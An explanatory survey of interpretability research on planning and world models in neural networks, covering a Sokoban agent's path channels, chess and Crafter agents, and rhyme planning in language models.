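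The kernels between short-term path channels produce this result by making each direction strengthen itself and suppress the others on the same square. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. "Down" strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does, which breaks the tie.

A simplified version shows how a small difference can determine which direction wins. At each tick, "down" becomes 1.5 times its old value minus half of "right", and "right" becomes 1.4 times its old value minus half of "down", with both kept between 0 and 1. The numbers are invented, but the network's weights follow the same pattern.

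| Tick | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Without the suppression, both values would rise to 1. In the real network, both routes likewise stayed active when the researchers set the kernels between the two channels to zero.

Shards bidding for plans would compete in a similar way. But here the competition is between two ways of getting a box to the same target, so we learn little from it about how a network might choose between different goals.

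### From the box's route to the agent's move

The agent has to stand behind a box to push it. For example, it must be on the square above a box to push it down. So the network copies the box's route into the agent's path channels, shifted by one square. These channels have their own extension kernels, which connect the agent to the box. This supports the earlier conclusion that the network plans for the boxes first.

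Four more channels, one per direction, pick out the move planned for the agent's current square. Another four spread that move across the whole board, where the final layers read it. After the agent moves, the encoder registers the new positions and cancels the part of the route the agent has just completed.

### Testing the account

If path channels hold the plan, wiping their memory should hurt the agent more than wiping the memory of other channels. To test this, the researchers replaced a group of channels at every step with what the network would have computed from the previous board alone, starting with a blank memory. This removes what the channels have built up over many steps but keeps what they can compute quickly.

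| Channels disrupted | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The second row compares equal numbers of channels, because disrupting more channels would probably do more damage. The path channels still matter about four times as much, but the other channels have some effect too. The researchers tried to reconstruct each channel from the current board and the agent's later moves. For the unlabeled channels, the average correlation was 40% with the later moves and 16% without them, so some of these channels may also hold parts of the plan.

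The researchers also edited channels to force a different move, and compared the results with the earlier edits based on probes:

| What was edited | Positions where an edit worked |
|---|---|
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Agent probe | 20.7% |

These figures use the earlier study's generous measure, which counts a position as a success if any alternative move can be forced. The advantage is small for boxes, with overlapping margins of error, but large for the agent's own path. The researchers attribute the remaining failures to positions where the agent is pushing a box, because the agent channels have no influence there. Edits to the channels that hold only the next move worked about 99% of the time, which is unsurprising because these channels are so close to the output.

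### Repairing the agent on larger boards

The agent trained on boards with an eight-by-eight playing area. It can solve the level with the dead end at 20 by 20 squares, but fails when the researchers enlarge the same level to 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. It fails because the activations in its path channels fade as the route gets longer, and the two ends never meet.

Suppose each square passes on 90% of the activation it receives. After 10 squares, 35% is left, which may be enough to complete a route, but after 40 squares, only 1.5% is left. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore multiplied the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2. The agent then solved the level at 40 by 40. The largest zigzag levels it could solve also grew from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25.

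Multiplying by 1.4 made the network brittle. On the 40-by-40 level, the plan got stuck in a loop and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. In the simplified example, a factor of 1.2 raises 90% to 108%, and 1.4 raises it to 126%. Routes that strengthen this much as they grow may become too strong for the negative signals to prune.

The repair supports the account, but it is imprecise because it strengthens nearly everything in the network's memory. The researchers also tried strengthening only the kernels of the path channels. This should be enough if those kernels alone extend routes, but it was less effective. Perhaps the stopping signals have to grow in proportion, or unexplained channels also help extend routes.

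### The same design in other networks

The algorithm might have been specific to one network, so the researchers trained four more from different random starting weights. An automatic method searched each network for channels that predicted future moves with a score above 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It found 28 to 36 such channels per network, including both short-term and long-term ones in each. All four networks had similar plan-extension kernels. The researchers also report winner-takes-all connections in all four, though the pattern was clearer in some than others.

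The automatic method is rough. On the original network, its labels for box and agent channels matched the handmade ones with an F1 of 74%. The comparison also covers only channels and kernels, and includes no edits to test what they do. Still, the same kinds of parts appear in all five networks, so they are unlikely to be an accident. All five have the same architecture and learned the same game, so another kind of network might plan Sokoban differently.

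The winner-takes-all connections appear early in training. In saved copies of the original network, they were absent for the first 10 million steps and had the right signs by 19 million, less than 1% of the way through. They kept getting stronger after that. This fits the early appearance of readable plans in the agent that Bush and colleagues trained.

### How the parts are coupled

In MuZero, one function predicts the result of a move and a separate search uses the prediction to choose a move. The Sokoban network does both at once. When a kernel copies "right" to the next square, it encodes that a box pushed right ends up there and adds another push to a possible route. The transition model has no separate output, so the rest of the network can't use its predictions without starting to plan the move.

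The same activations serve as both plan and preference. Their position and channel specify the move, and their strength determines whether the move stays in the plan. Strengthening "right" on a square therefore adds that move to the plan and makes the network favour it, so no experiment could separate the two effects.

This arrangement would make the agent awkward to retarget, because editing path channels changes only its routes. Editing the signals that mark the targets, where routes begin, is more promising. If an empty square produced the signal for a target, routes should grow backwards from it, and the agent should push a box there. Even then, as with the mouse and the cheese, it would be unclear whether the edit had changed a belief ("there is a target here") or a motive ("boxes belong here").

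The transition model is also incomplete. It covers the movement of one box at a time, and the network has no single representation of the whole board's future state. The part of the algorithm the researchers have traced finds routes for individual boxes, which is probably the easier part of the game, since much of Sokoban's difficulty comes from boxes getting in each other's way. The researchers can't yet explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. They also can't explain why moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle's shape, sometimes leads to a different plan that is no better. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, the version of the paper published in 2026, describes the kernels more modestly as "part of a learned transition model".

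### Do the activations measure value?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the strengths of path activations are analogous to a value function. These strengths rise along routes that connect a box to a target, fall along routes that run into walls, and determine which route the agent chooses. But a value function should also reflect how much reward each route would bring.

The agent loses 0.1 points with every step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target and gains 10 for finishing the level. If one route takes 7 pushes and another takes 13, the shorter one is worth at least 0.6 points more. The agent usually takes the shorter route. This could be because the network rates shorter routes more highly, or only because shorter routes are complete sooner. If a route grows by one square from each end at a time, a 7-square route is finished after 4 rounds and a 13-square route after 7, by which time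 the shorter route has already suppressed the longer one.

To test these explanations, the researchers used a level with a short route and a long route to the target. They set the network's memory to contain all but two squares of each route. The network completed both and then chose the longer one, because its straight final stretch produced a stronger activation at the target. When three squares were missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the network chose the shorter one. So the network favours whichever route connects first and most strongly, regardless of length. The test used a single level and an artificial starting point, but the result is what we would expect from the kernels and the opposite of what a value function that penalised each step would produce.

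The network's critic does account for that penalty. The researchers think the critic counts the active squares in the path channels. This fits the earlier probe results and would mean that the critic's estimate plays no part in choosing the plan.

The path activations therefore seem better described as a measure of how promising a route looks. They let the network compare options, as a value function does, but they don't estimate reward. In their slides, the researchers call the finding "sort of a value function".

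### The spacetime attractor

Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain's prefrontal cortex plans using a similar mechanism, called a spacetime attractor. An attractor network's activity settles into a stable pattern, which in this case is a plan. Each neuron represents being in a certain place after a certain number of moves, so the network can represent a whole journey at once.

The connections contain a map. Let M be 1 for each pair of places i and j where the agent can move from j to i, and 0 otherwise. Let R be the reward for being at place i after δ moves, and let β set how much reward matters. In simplified form, the activity r settles where

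$$r_{\delta,i} \;\propto\; e^{\beta R_{\delta,i}} \times \sum_j M_{ij}\, r_{\delta-1,j} \times \sum_k M_{ki}\, r_{\delta+1,k}$$

A place is active if it is rewarding, if the agent can reach it from its planned position one move earlier, and if the agent can reach the next place in the plan from it. In the corridor, suppose the agent is on B and the reward draws it to D in two moves. Square A is next to B but not D, so its activity for the move in between is 1 × 0 = 0. Square C is next to both, so its activity is 1 × 1 = 1. The network finds the route without trying the alternatives one by one.

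The researchers first built such a network by hand, then trained ordinary recurrent networks to choose the best moves in a small maze where the reward at every place kept changing. These networks developed much the same design. The connections between the neurons for one move and those for the next had a correlation of 0.91 with the map of the maze, compared with 0.72 for maps of other mazes. (The second figure is high because small mazes have much in common.) When the researchers strongly activated one place on the second-best route, the plan switched to that entire route, then switched back when they stopped. Networks trained with only a single goal per maze didn't reliably develop this design, which suggests that it is worth the neurons it uses only when the task is demanding enough.

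The resemblance to the Sokoban agent is close. In both, the connections encode which moves are possible, plans spread forwards from the present and backwards from the goal, and alternatives suppress each other. The hand-built attractor also reproduces the result with the two routes. It normally settles on the shorter route, but settles on the longer one if its activity starts close to it.

The attractor network and the Sokoban agent differ in how they store the map and the goal. The attractor's connections describe a particular maze, although versions trained on many mazes can switch connections on and off to suit the walls. The Sokoban agent's kernels encode one general rule about pushing boxes and apply it everywhere. The attractor also receives the reward for each place and time as a separate input, so a researcher can change its goal without altering its map. The Sokoban network has no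 such input. The attractor remains a theory about the brain, since existing recordings can't test it directly. Its trained versions also learned by copying ideal moves instead of by trial and error. But it shows that a network can combine its transition model with its search, as the Sokoban agent does, and still keep its goal separate.

### Is the agent a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues say that the Sokoban agent is a mesa-optimizer, and that earlier work offered no clear example of one. They also say that its learned objective differs harmlessly from its reward, because the objective leaves out the penalty for each step. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search guided by an objective that is "explicitly represented within the system".

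The agent largely meets the requirement to search, since it develops several routes at once, abandons blocked ones and keeps the strongest. The kernels also explain why the earlier probes found no separate values for competing plans. The plans compete square by square, without using a score for a whole plan.

The requirement of an explicit objective is harder to meet. The agent's goal depends on where the encoder starts routes, how strongly the kernels extend them and where negative signals stop them. Together, these lead boxes to targets, but none of them represents "boxes on targets" as a standard for evaluating plans. One could argue that an objective spread over many weights is still an objective, since the definition doesn't specify how explicit the representation has to be. On a strict reading, though, the researchers have found a planner whose goal is built into the way it plans. The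 abstract of the 2026 version calls the algorithm "planning-like" and mentions neither a mesa-optimizer nor a value function.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an earlier, simpler network trained to mark the path between two points in a maze without loops. It seems to spread positive values from the two points and negative values from the dead ends. At each junction, it continues only once all but one of the branches are filled, with a positive value if any of them was positive. At the end, only the path remains. The post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but says it is of little use for studying more capable optimizers because that is all it can do.

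The Sokoban agent goes further, since it has to choose between routes and coordinate four boxes, but the range of goals it can pursue is almost as narrow. Its kernels extend routes for boxes and for the agent, and the box routes end at targets.

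## World models recovered from a policy and from a critic

Researchers found the Sokoban agent's knowledge of how boxes move by tracing individual weights, which is slow and practical only in a small network. Two other approaches don't require examining weights or activations. In one, a researcher gives an agent pairs of goals to choose between and infers from its choices what it must know about its environment. In the other, a researcher alters a situation and records how the agent's critic rates the new version.

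### What a general agent must know

Richens and colleagues proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals has a transition model encoded in its policy. They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, where every state can be reached from every other and the transition probabilities never change. They also assume that the agent sees the full state and chooses its actions without randomness.

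The agent also receives a goal as input. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal can also be a chain of these that the agent must complete in order, or a choice between such chains. The depth of a goal, n, is the length of its longest chain.

For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed at a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time.

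Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. Someone who can only query the policy can then calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability P = 0.5, the error at depth 101 is at most 0.07 for a perfect agent and 0.22 for an agent with δ = 0.9. The second bound falls to 0.07 only at depth 1,001. So even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate world model if it keeps some of its skill over very long chains. Rare transitions are an exception. For P = 0.01, the bound for a perfect agent at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than P, so the agent's world model could assign the transition zero probability.

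### Recovering one transition

Take the corridor again, without any food, and suppose the floor at B is slippery. Moving right from B leads to C 70% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent on B. The agent starts on D. To recover the 70% from its choices, we give it a goal with two alternatives:

- Move right first. Then, in ten tries at moving right from B, reach C at most k times.
- Move left first. Then, in ten tries at moving right from B, reach C more than k times.

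The agent walks back to B between tries. It can't influence how many tries succeed, so it does best by picking the more likely alternative, and its first move reveals which one it picked.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Left |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Left |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Right |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Right |

The agent switches from left to right at k = 7, so the estimate is 7/10 = 0.7. This is exact only by luck, because ten tries give the goal a depth of 21, for which the theorem guarantees only an error of no more than about 0.145. A less competent agent with δ = 0.4 could still go left at k = 7, because 38% is just over 0.6 × 62%. It would then switch later, and the estimate would be 0.8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result recovers the whole transition model.

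An agent that wrongly believed the probability was 0.9, and chose accordingly, would switch at k = 9. The procedure can therefore also recover mistaken beliefs, as long as the agent acts sensibly on them.

The two alternatives in this example cover 1,024 possible orders of success and failure. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) showed that goals with only two chains are enough, such as "succeed ten times in a row, or fail three times in a row". If each attempt has a 70% chance of success, ten successes in a row have a 2.8% chance, two failures 9% and three failures 2.7%. An optimal agent therefore prefers two failures to ten successes, but ten successes to three failures. From those two choices, we can infer that the probability of success is between about 0.70 and 0.75.

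Richens and colleagues used similarly simple goals to test the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps. At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply, but the procedure still worked. However, these agents planned with an explicit model learned from the random steps, so the experiment confirms that the procedure can recover a model known to be there but doesn't show that model-free training produces one.

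### What the theorem leaves open

The procedure treats the agent as a black box, so it can't locate the model or even show that the model is a distinct part of the agent. A huge table with an entry for every goal would pass the test, and someone could work out the 70% from its entries, although the table never predicts anything. The theorem proves that the policy contains the information, which is the weakest of the three claims a researcher might make about an agent's internals.

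Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it is also an open question whether the agent consults a model when it acts. Cifuentes extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, and the proof illustrates why the question is open. It describes an optimal agent that uses its knowledge of the transition only to choose its first move, and then moves at random. Random movement eventually completes all the tries because the goals have no deadline.

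The extension requires δ below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives achieves at least half the best possible chance of success and reveals nothing. The goals must also refer to the true state. If they referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions.

Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need a transition model. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind can't be used to bound any transition probability. For example, an agent on B whose goal is to be on C at the next step only has to know that right is its best move, whether that move works 10% or 100% of the time.

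The mouse and the Sokoban agent look further ahead than that, but each learned from a single reward instead of a large set of goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that, in an environment with n states and m actions, the optimal policy for a single reward gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment to an observer who started with no knowledge of it. For the corridor, that is 4 × log₂ 2 = 4 bits, or one per square, which is enough to record the better move on each square but far too little to specify the probabilities. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a game-playing agent with one reward contains a full transition model.

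### From values back to transitions

Values can reveal transitions too. Put the cheese back on D, worth 10, with each move costing 1 and the floor at B still slippery. An accurate agent values C at 9. It values B at 7.57, which is also the value of moving right from B. If p is the chance of reaching C, these numbers must satisfy

$$7.57 = -1 + 9p + 7.57(1 - p)$$

and solving for p gives 0.7. When an action has more than two possible results, one equation isn't enough, but the agent's values for other goals can supply more. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions under which a researcher can recover an environment's dynamics from the action values of a model-free agent that accepts many goals. Its method also worked well in experiments whose goals fell far short of those conditions.

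An ordinary critic provides much less information, because it outputs one number per state for one reward. Suppose someone swapped the effects of "left" and "right" throughout the corridor and retrained the agent. The transition model would change but every square would keep its value, so the critic's estimates can't show which action has which effect.

### Altering the game and watching the critic

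In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) argue that a critic learns an implicit world model. They trained an agent on Crafter with PPO, a standard model-free method. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond, plus 0.1 for each point of health it gains and minus 0.1 for each point it loses. It sees only its surroundings and inventory, and has no memory.

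After 10 billion training steps, the researchers froze the network and recorded 10,000 episodes. They then changed only chosen features of a game state and checked whether the critic ranked the versions as an expert would.

| Change to the state | Expected ranking | States that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the diamond, the iron pickaxe needed to mine it, or both | Highest with both present | 95.6% |
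| Remove the iron, the stone pickaxe needed to mine it, or both | Highest with both present | 87.7% |
| Make a ripe plant unripe | Ripe above unripe | 99.3% |
| Remove visible water at high and low levels of health and thirst | Water adds most when the agent is weak and thirsty | 82.3% |
| Remove visible cows at high and low levels of health and hunger | Cows add most when the agent is weak and hungry | 83.2% |
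| Swap inventories from early and late in an episode | Late inventory lowers the value in both | 89.1% |

To avoid an obvious confounder, they left out states in which the agent had the materials to make a new pickaxe immediately.

They also repeated the mining and plant tests on copies of the network saved during training. The early results were noisy, but the critic's rankings improved as the agent began to complete the achievement in question. The agent learned some achievements much later than others:

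| Training steps | Collects iron | Collects a diamond | Eats a ripe plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 million | 76.5% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 1 billion | 93.4% | 14.9% | 3.3% |
| 10 billion | 98.3% | 30.5% | 20.3% |
| 100 billion | 100% | 41.7% | 52.8% |

### Where the critic goes wrong

The inventory result is partly a success, because each achievement earns a reward only once and a full inventory is a good sign that the agent has already collected most of the rewards. But the critic relies too heavily on this sign. It usually rates a state with stone and a wood pickaxe below the same state without the pickaxe, although the agent needs that pickaxe to mine stone. In one episode, its estimate had dropped almost to zero by step 300, though the agent had yet to find the diamond, and recovered only when a diamond came into view around step 610.

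The agent also walked into lava in 69% of episodes, which ended them. Just before it did so, the critic's estimate was negative in 72% of cases, and food, water or energy was nearly always low. The critic was probably right about the rewards, and the fault was in the reward function. The agent loses 0.1 reward for each point of health it loses, while lava ends the episode without a penalty. Even if the agent regains a point ten steps after losing it, discounting makes the gain worth only 0.09. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and became much better at collecting diamonds and eating plants.

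### Dynamics or associations with reward

Naderi and colleagues reason that a critic that had only learned correlations would give a higher value to any state with a diamond, whether or not the agent could mine it. Their diamond test doesn't fully rule out such a critic. A critic that adds 0.5 for a visible diamond and 0.1 for an iron pickaxe, with no rule connecting the two, would rank the state with both highest every time and score 100%. A stricter test would check that the diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe than when it doesn't. The water and food tests already have this stricter form. The inventory results also make the simple additive critic less plausible, since extra items usually lower the estimate.

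Even with a perfect score on the stricter test, the critic might have learned only that a diamond together with an iron pickaxe is usually followed by reward. It could associate this combination with reward without predicting what mining does to the game. This explanation is plausible because all the diamond states came from the moment just before the agent collected its first diamond, when the reward was one step away. It also fits the improvement during training, since the rankings became reliable once the agent was earning the reward.

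The results therefore show that the critic is sensitive to several of the game's rules, at least in one agent from one training run, but they don't show that it has a transition model. Naderi and colleagues changed the network's inputs, not its activations, so the experiments can't show where the network encodes any information about the rules or whether the policy uses it.

### Foragers that return to their food

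Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, describe similar agents in the opposite way. They also used PPO, in a survival game adapted from Craftax, but gave the network a memory of 512 units. Each episode takes place in a new arena of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only a 9 by 11 window of it. The agent has to find cows and water, sleep, and avoid predators.

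The trained agents first explored in widening loops, much as ants and bees do, and later returned to food patches by direct routes. In 7,978 choices about which patch to revisit, five agents favoured patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, and tended to avoid those where they had met predators. Agents without memory got stuck in small loops and died sooner. A linear probe could predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than chance.

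Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this planning-like behaviour and conclude that it can emerge without an explicit world model. Their agent, like the one in the Crafter study, had no built-in model, and Naderi and colleagues claim only that the Crafter agent learned an implicit one. The disagreement is therefore about whether the learned network contains something that should be called a world model.

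The position probe is weak evidence that it does. The researchers had also trained the network to report its position relative to where it started. Without that training objective, the probe's accuracy fell to chance, but the agents' movements changed little, although they performed worse in large arenas. Much of the behaviour therefore doesn't depend on a position that a linear probe can read. A predictable future position also doesn't require a plan, since an agent that habitually walks from a certain place to the nearest lake is predictable too.

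### Evidence that would decide

The two descriptions predict different behaviour when an agent has to use a fact about its environment for a new purpose. Suppose researchers add a tile that carries the forager to a distant spot, and train it with the tile only when it is thirsty and there is water at that spot. They then freeze the weights, make the agent hungry, let it find a cow at that spot, and return it to the tile. An agent that has learned where the tile leads should use it to reach the cow, while one that has only learned to step on the tile when thirsty has no reason to. The first agent should also ignore the tile when the only cow is somewhere else, which would rule out a general attraction to tiles.

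A comparable test for the Crafter critic would use diamonds that the agent can see but can't reach, in layouts that were rare in training. If the critic's estimate fell when water cut off the only route and rose again when a path opened, a simple association between diamonds and reward couldn't explain both changes. A more elaborate association might, so this evidence would be suggestive at best.

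Looking inside the network would be a more direct test. Researchers could train probes to read the network's predicted result for each available action, including actions the agent doesn't take, and then edit one of those predictions. If the critic's estimate or the forager's route changed to match the edit, much as Othello-GPT's moves did when its internal board was edited, the network would be using a transition model. If the probes did no better than probes on the raw observations, and edits had no effect, learned associations would be the better explanation, although the probes might have missed a model stored in another form.

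## Looking ahead in chess networks and language models

Researchers can more easily say in advance what a network should predict in a chess puzzle or a rhymed couplet than what a forager or a Crafter agent should predict. In a puzzle, they know the best move two turns ahead, and in a couplet, they know which sounds can end the second line, so they can check whether a network that outputs one move or one word at a time already represents a later one.

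This counts as planning only if the later item also shapes the present choice and the network compares alternatives by their consequences. Comparison is the weakest part of the case for planning here, as it was for the Sokoban agent.

### Two moves ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network, normally combines its network with a tree search like MuZero's. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network takes one position and gives a probability for each legal move.

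The network is a transformer, a design that keeps separate activations for each position in its input and uses attention heads to move information between positions. In a language model the positions are tokens (words or pieces of words), but in Leela they are the 64 squares of the board, so researchers can examine what the network stores at a particular square.

A network can play many positions well by rules of thumb. To find harder ones, Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move. They discarded the puzzles that a smaller version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4, the third move counting both players' turns.

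They then used resampling to find out whether h4 matters when Leela chooses the knight move. For each puzzle they made a slightly different board, for example by removing a piece. They picked changes that had a large effect on Leela's choice but a small effect on the weaker network's, since a rule of thumb would probably miss those. They swapped in activations from the changed board at one square, in one layer, at a time. The measure was the fall in the log odds of the correct move, where p is its probability:

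$$\text{log odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

| Square replaced in layer 10 | Average fall in log odds | A 50% chance would become |
|---|---|---|
| Where the third move lands (h4 in the example) | 1.88 | 13% |
| The most influential of the other squares | 0.55 | 37% |

The second row leaves out two squares. The square that differed between the boards mattered most in early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in late layers. Information therefore seems to pass from the changed square to h4 and then to g6, where the network needs it to choose the knight move.

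One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry out the last step. It has 4,096 connections, one for each ordered pair of squares (including each square with itself). Zeroing just the connection that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had a smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, the network evidently did not need this connection.

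Other heads link squares in the pattern of a knight's, bishop's or rook's moves. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. Across all three kinds of piece, edits like this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions. Doing the same to the heads for other pieces had little effect. These heads seem to compute what a piece could do after a move that hasn't been made yet, which is part of what a transition model would do.

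Finally, the researchers trained a simple probe to predict the third move from the network's activations and the square where the first move lands. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

Together, these experiments are good evidence that Leela represents a later move and that this representation influences the move it chooses now. The evidence comes from difficult tactical positions, many involving sacrifices, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the opponent didn't reply by moving to the square where the first move landed. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, and say they didn't test whether the network compares several.

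### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's square influenced the first move in most kinds of puzzle. Probes predicted the seventh move's square better than chance, but with low accuracy.

The head in layer 12 responded more to the pattern of moves than to their timing. It was most important when two consecutive moves landed on the same square and the next landed elsewhere, as when a knight moves to g6, a pawn captures it there, and the following move is to another square. This was true whether the pattern began at the first move or the third. The head also mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in the rest. We would expect a general procedure to reuse one mechanism for different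 moves, but Cruz accepts that the results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Cruz also looked for rival lines in 609 puzzles where Leela gave two first moves about equal probability. Disturbing the square of the *third* move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the *first* move of the other. Of the chess experiments, this one comes closest to showing that the network compares moves by their consequences. However, the move probabilities add up to 1, so weakening the support for one move helps its rival. The head in layer 12 also seemed to handle each line separately. The network might score each first move based on its continuation and favour the move with the higher score. We don't know whether that score estimates how the game would turn out or only how familiar the pattern is.

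### Winning moves that Leela doesn't play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela sometimes works out a winning line and then plays something else. They used a version of the logit lens to read the network's preferred move after every layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. They call these forgotten puzzles.

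The look-ahead seemed to work in these positions. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved, and the same connections between squares mattered. But 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of them Leela played a quiet move instead. The late layers increasingly favoured safe positions over attacking ones. To test whether this caused the failures, Sandmann and colleagues steered a late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

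That figure probably overstates how specific the edit was. In a broader set of puzzles, the same steering also let Leela solve 34% of those that no layer had solved before, so it did more than uncover answers the network had already found. Puzzles tend to reward attacking play, and a general push towards attack would help whether or not a layer had already found the answer. The edit also made Leela fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved, while it newly solved 519.

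The researchers gave Leela's network the position after the correct move and the position after the move it had chosen. Its value output rated the first position higher in 97% of the forgotten puzzles. A network that chose moves by comparing these ratings would have got nearly all of them right. But the ratings came from separate runs on later positions, so the network didn't have them when it chose. As with MuZero, a good value function helps only if it is used to choose moves. In the full engine, the external search makes this comparison, and the engine does find the forgotten moves if it searches long enough.

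### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of planning in language models comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

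The researchers tested whether Claude wrote most of the line before looking for a rhyme. They built a replacement model, which imitates part of Claude's processing with 30 million features like those of a sparse autoencoder. They then drew an attribution graph, which traces how active features contribute to one another and to a chosen output.

Working back from the word "rabbit", the researchers found that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which sets up a comparison with a rabbit.

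The researchers tested this in Claude. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When they also added a feature for "green", taken from another poem, Claude could end the line with "green" instead. Of the positions they tried, this edit worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made Claude end its line with that word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green".

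The 70% measures how often Claude ended the line with a word that the researchers had inserted, not how often it plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have planned, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features.

Attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. The replacement model imitates Claude imperfectly. It also copies Claude's attention patterns without explaining them, so the graphs can't show why information moves from one word to another. The edits to Claude are therefore stronger evidence than the graphs, because they show that a represented word can shape the line leading up to it, at least in some poems. Two candidate words were active at once, but nobody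 tested whether Claude compared the lines that each would lead to.

### Latent planning and model size

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for latent planning, meaning planning that a model doesn't write down. The model must have a representation of a later word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept (forward planning). The same representation must also cause the model to write earlier text that prepares for that word or concept (backward planning).

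The second condition excludes some cases that look like planning. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and that representation may later cause it to write the word. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called, so the representation doesn't shape the text leading up to "Austin".

Hanna and Ameisen looked for sentences in which the next word does depend on a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. They tested five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters:

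| Parameters | Chose "an" when it was correct | Features for the planned word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Seldom active |
| 4 and 8 billion | Sometimes, and more often in the larger model | Far fewer active when the model failed |
| 14 billion | Over 80% of the time | Many active whether or not it succeeded |

Ablating the features for words like "accountant" made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five made failing models better at it, while multiplying random features didn't help. Freezing all the other features made the effects of these edits much weaker, so the planned word seems to act partly through later features that promote "a" or "an".

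The results were similar when the models had to choose between "is" and "are", and weaker for the Spanish articles "el" and "la". In the "is" and "are" task, smaller models could work out that one dog was left but didn't use that number to choose the earlier verb, so they wrote "there are 1 dog".

These tasks need only a word or so of foresight. For couplets, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which counts as forward planning by their definition. Without steering, the larger model rhymed about 60% of the time.

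To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the steered line and from the original line, and had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme equally often in each case, so the changed words in the steered line hadn't made that rhyme any easier to reach. The researchers did find signs of planning over shorter distances. When they steered models towards a particular word in simple stories, the larger models more often built a suitable phrase around it, such as "in the night". But the features involved appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

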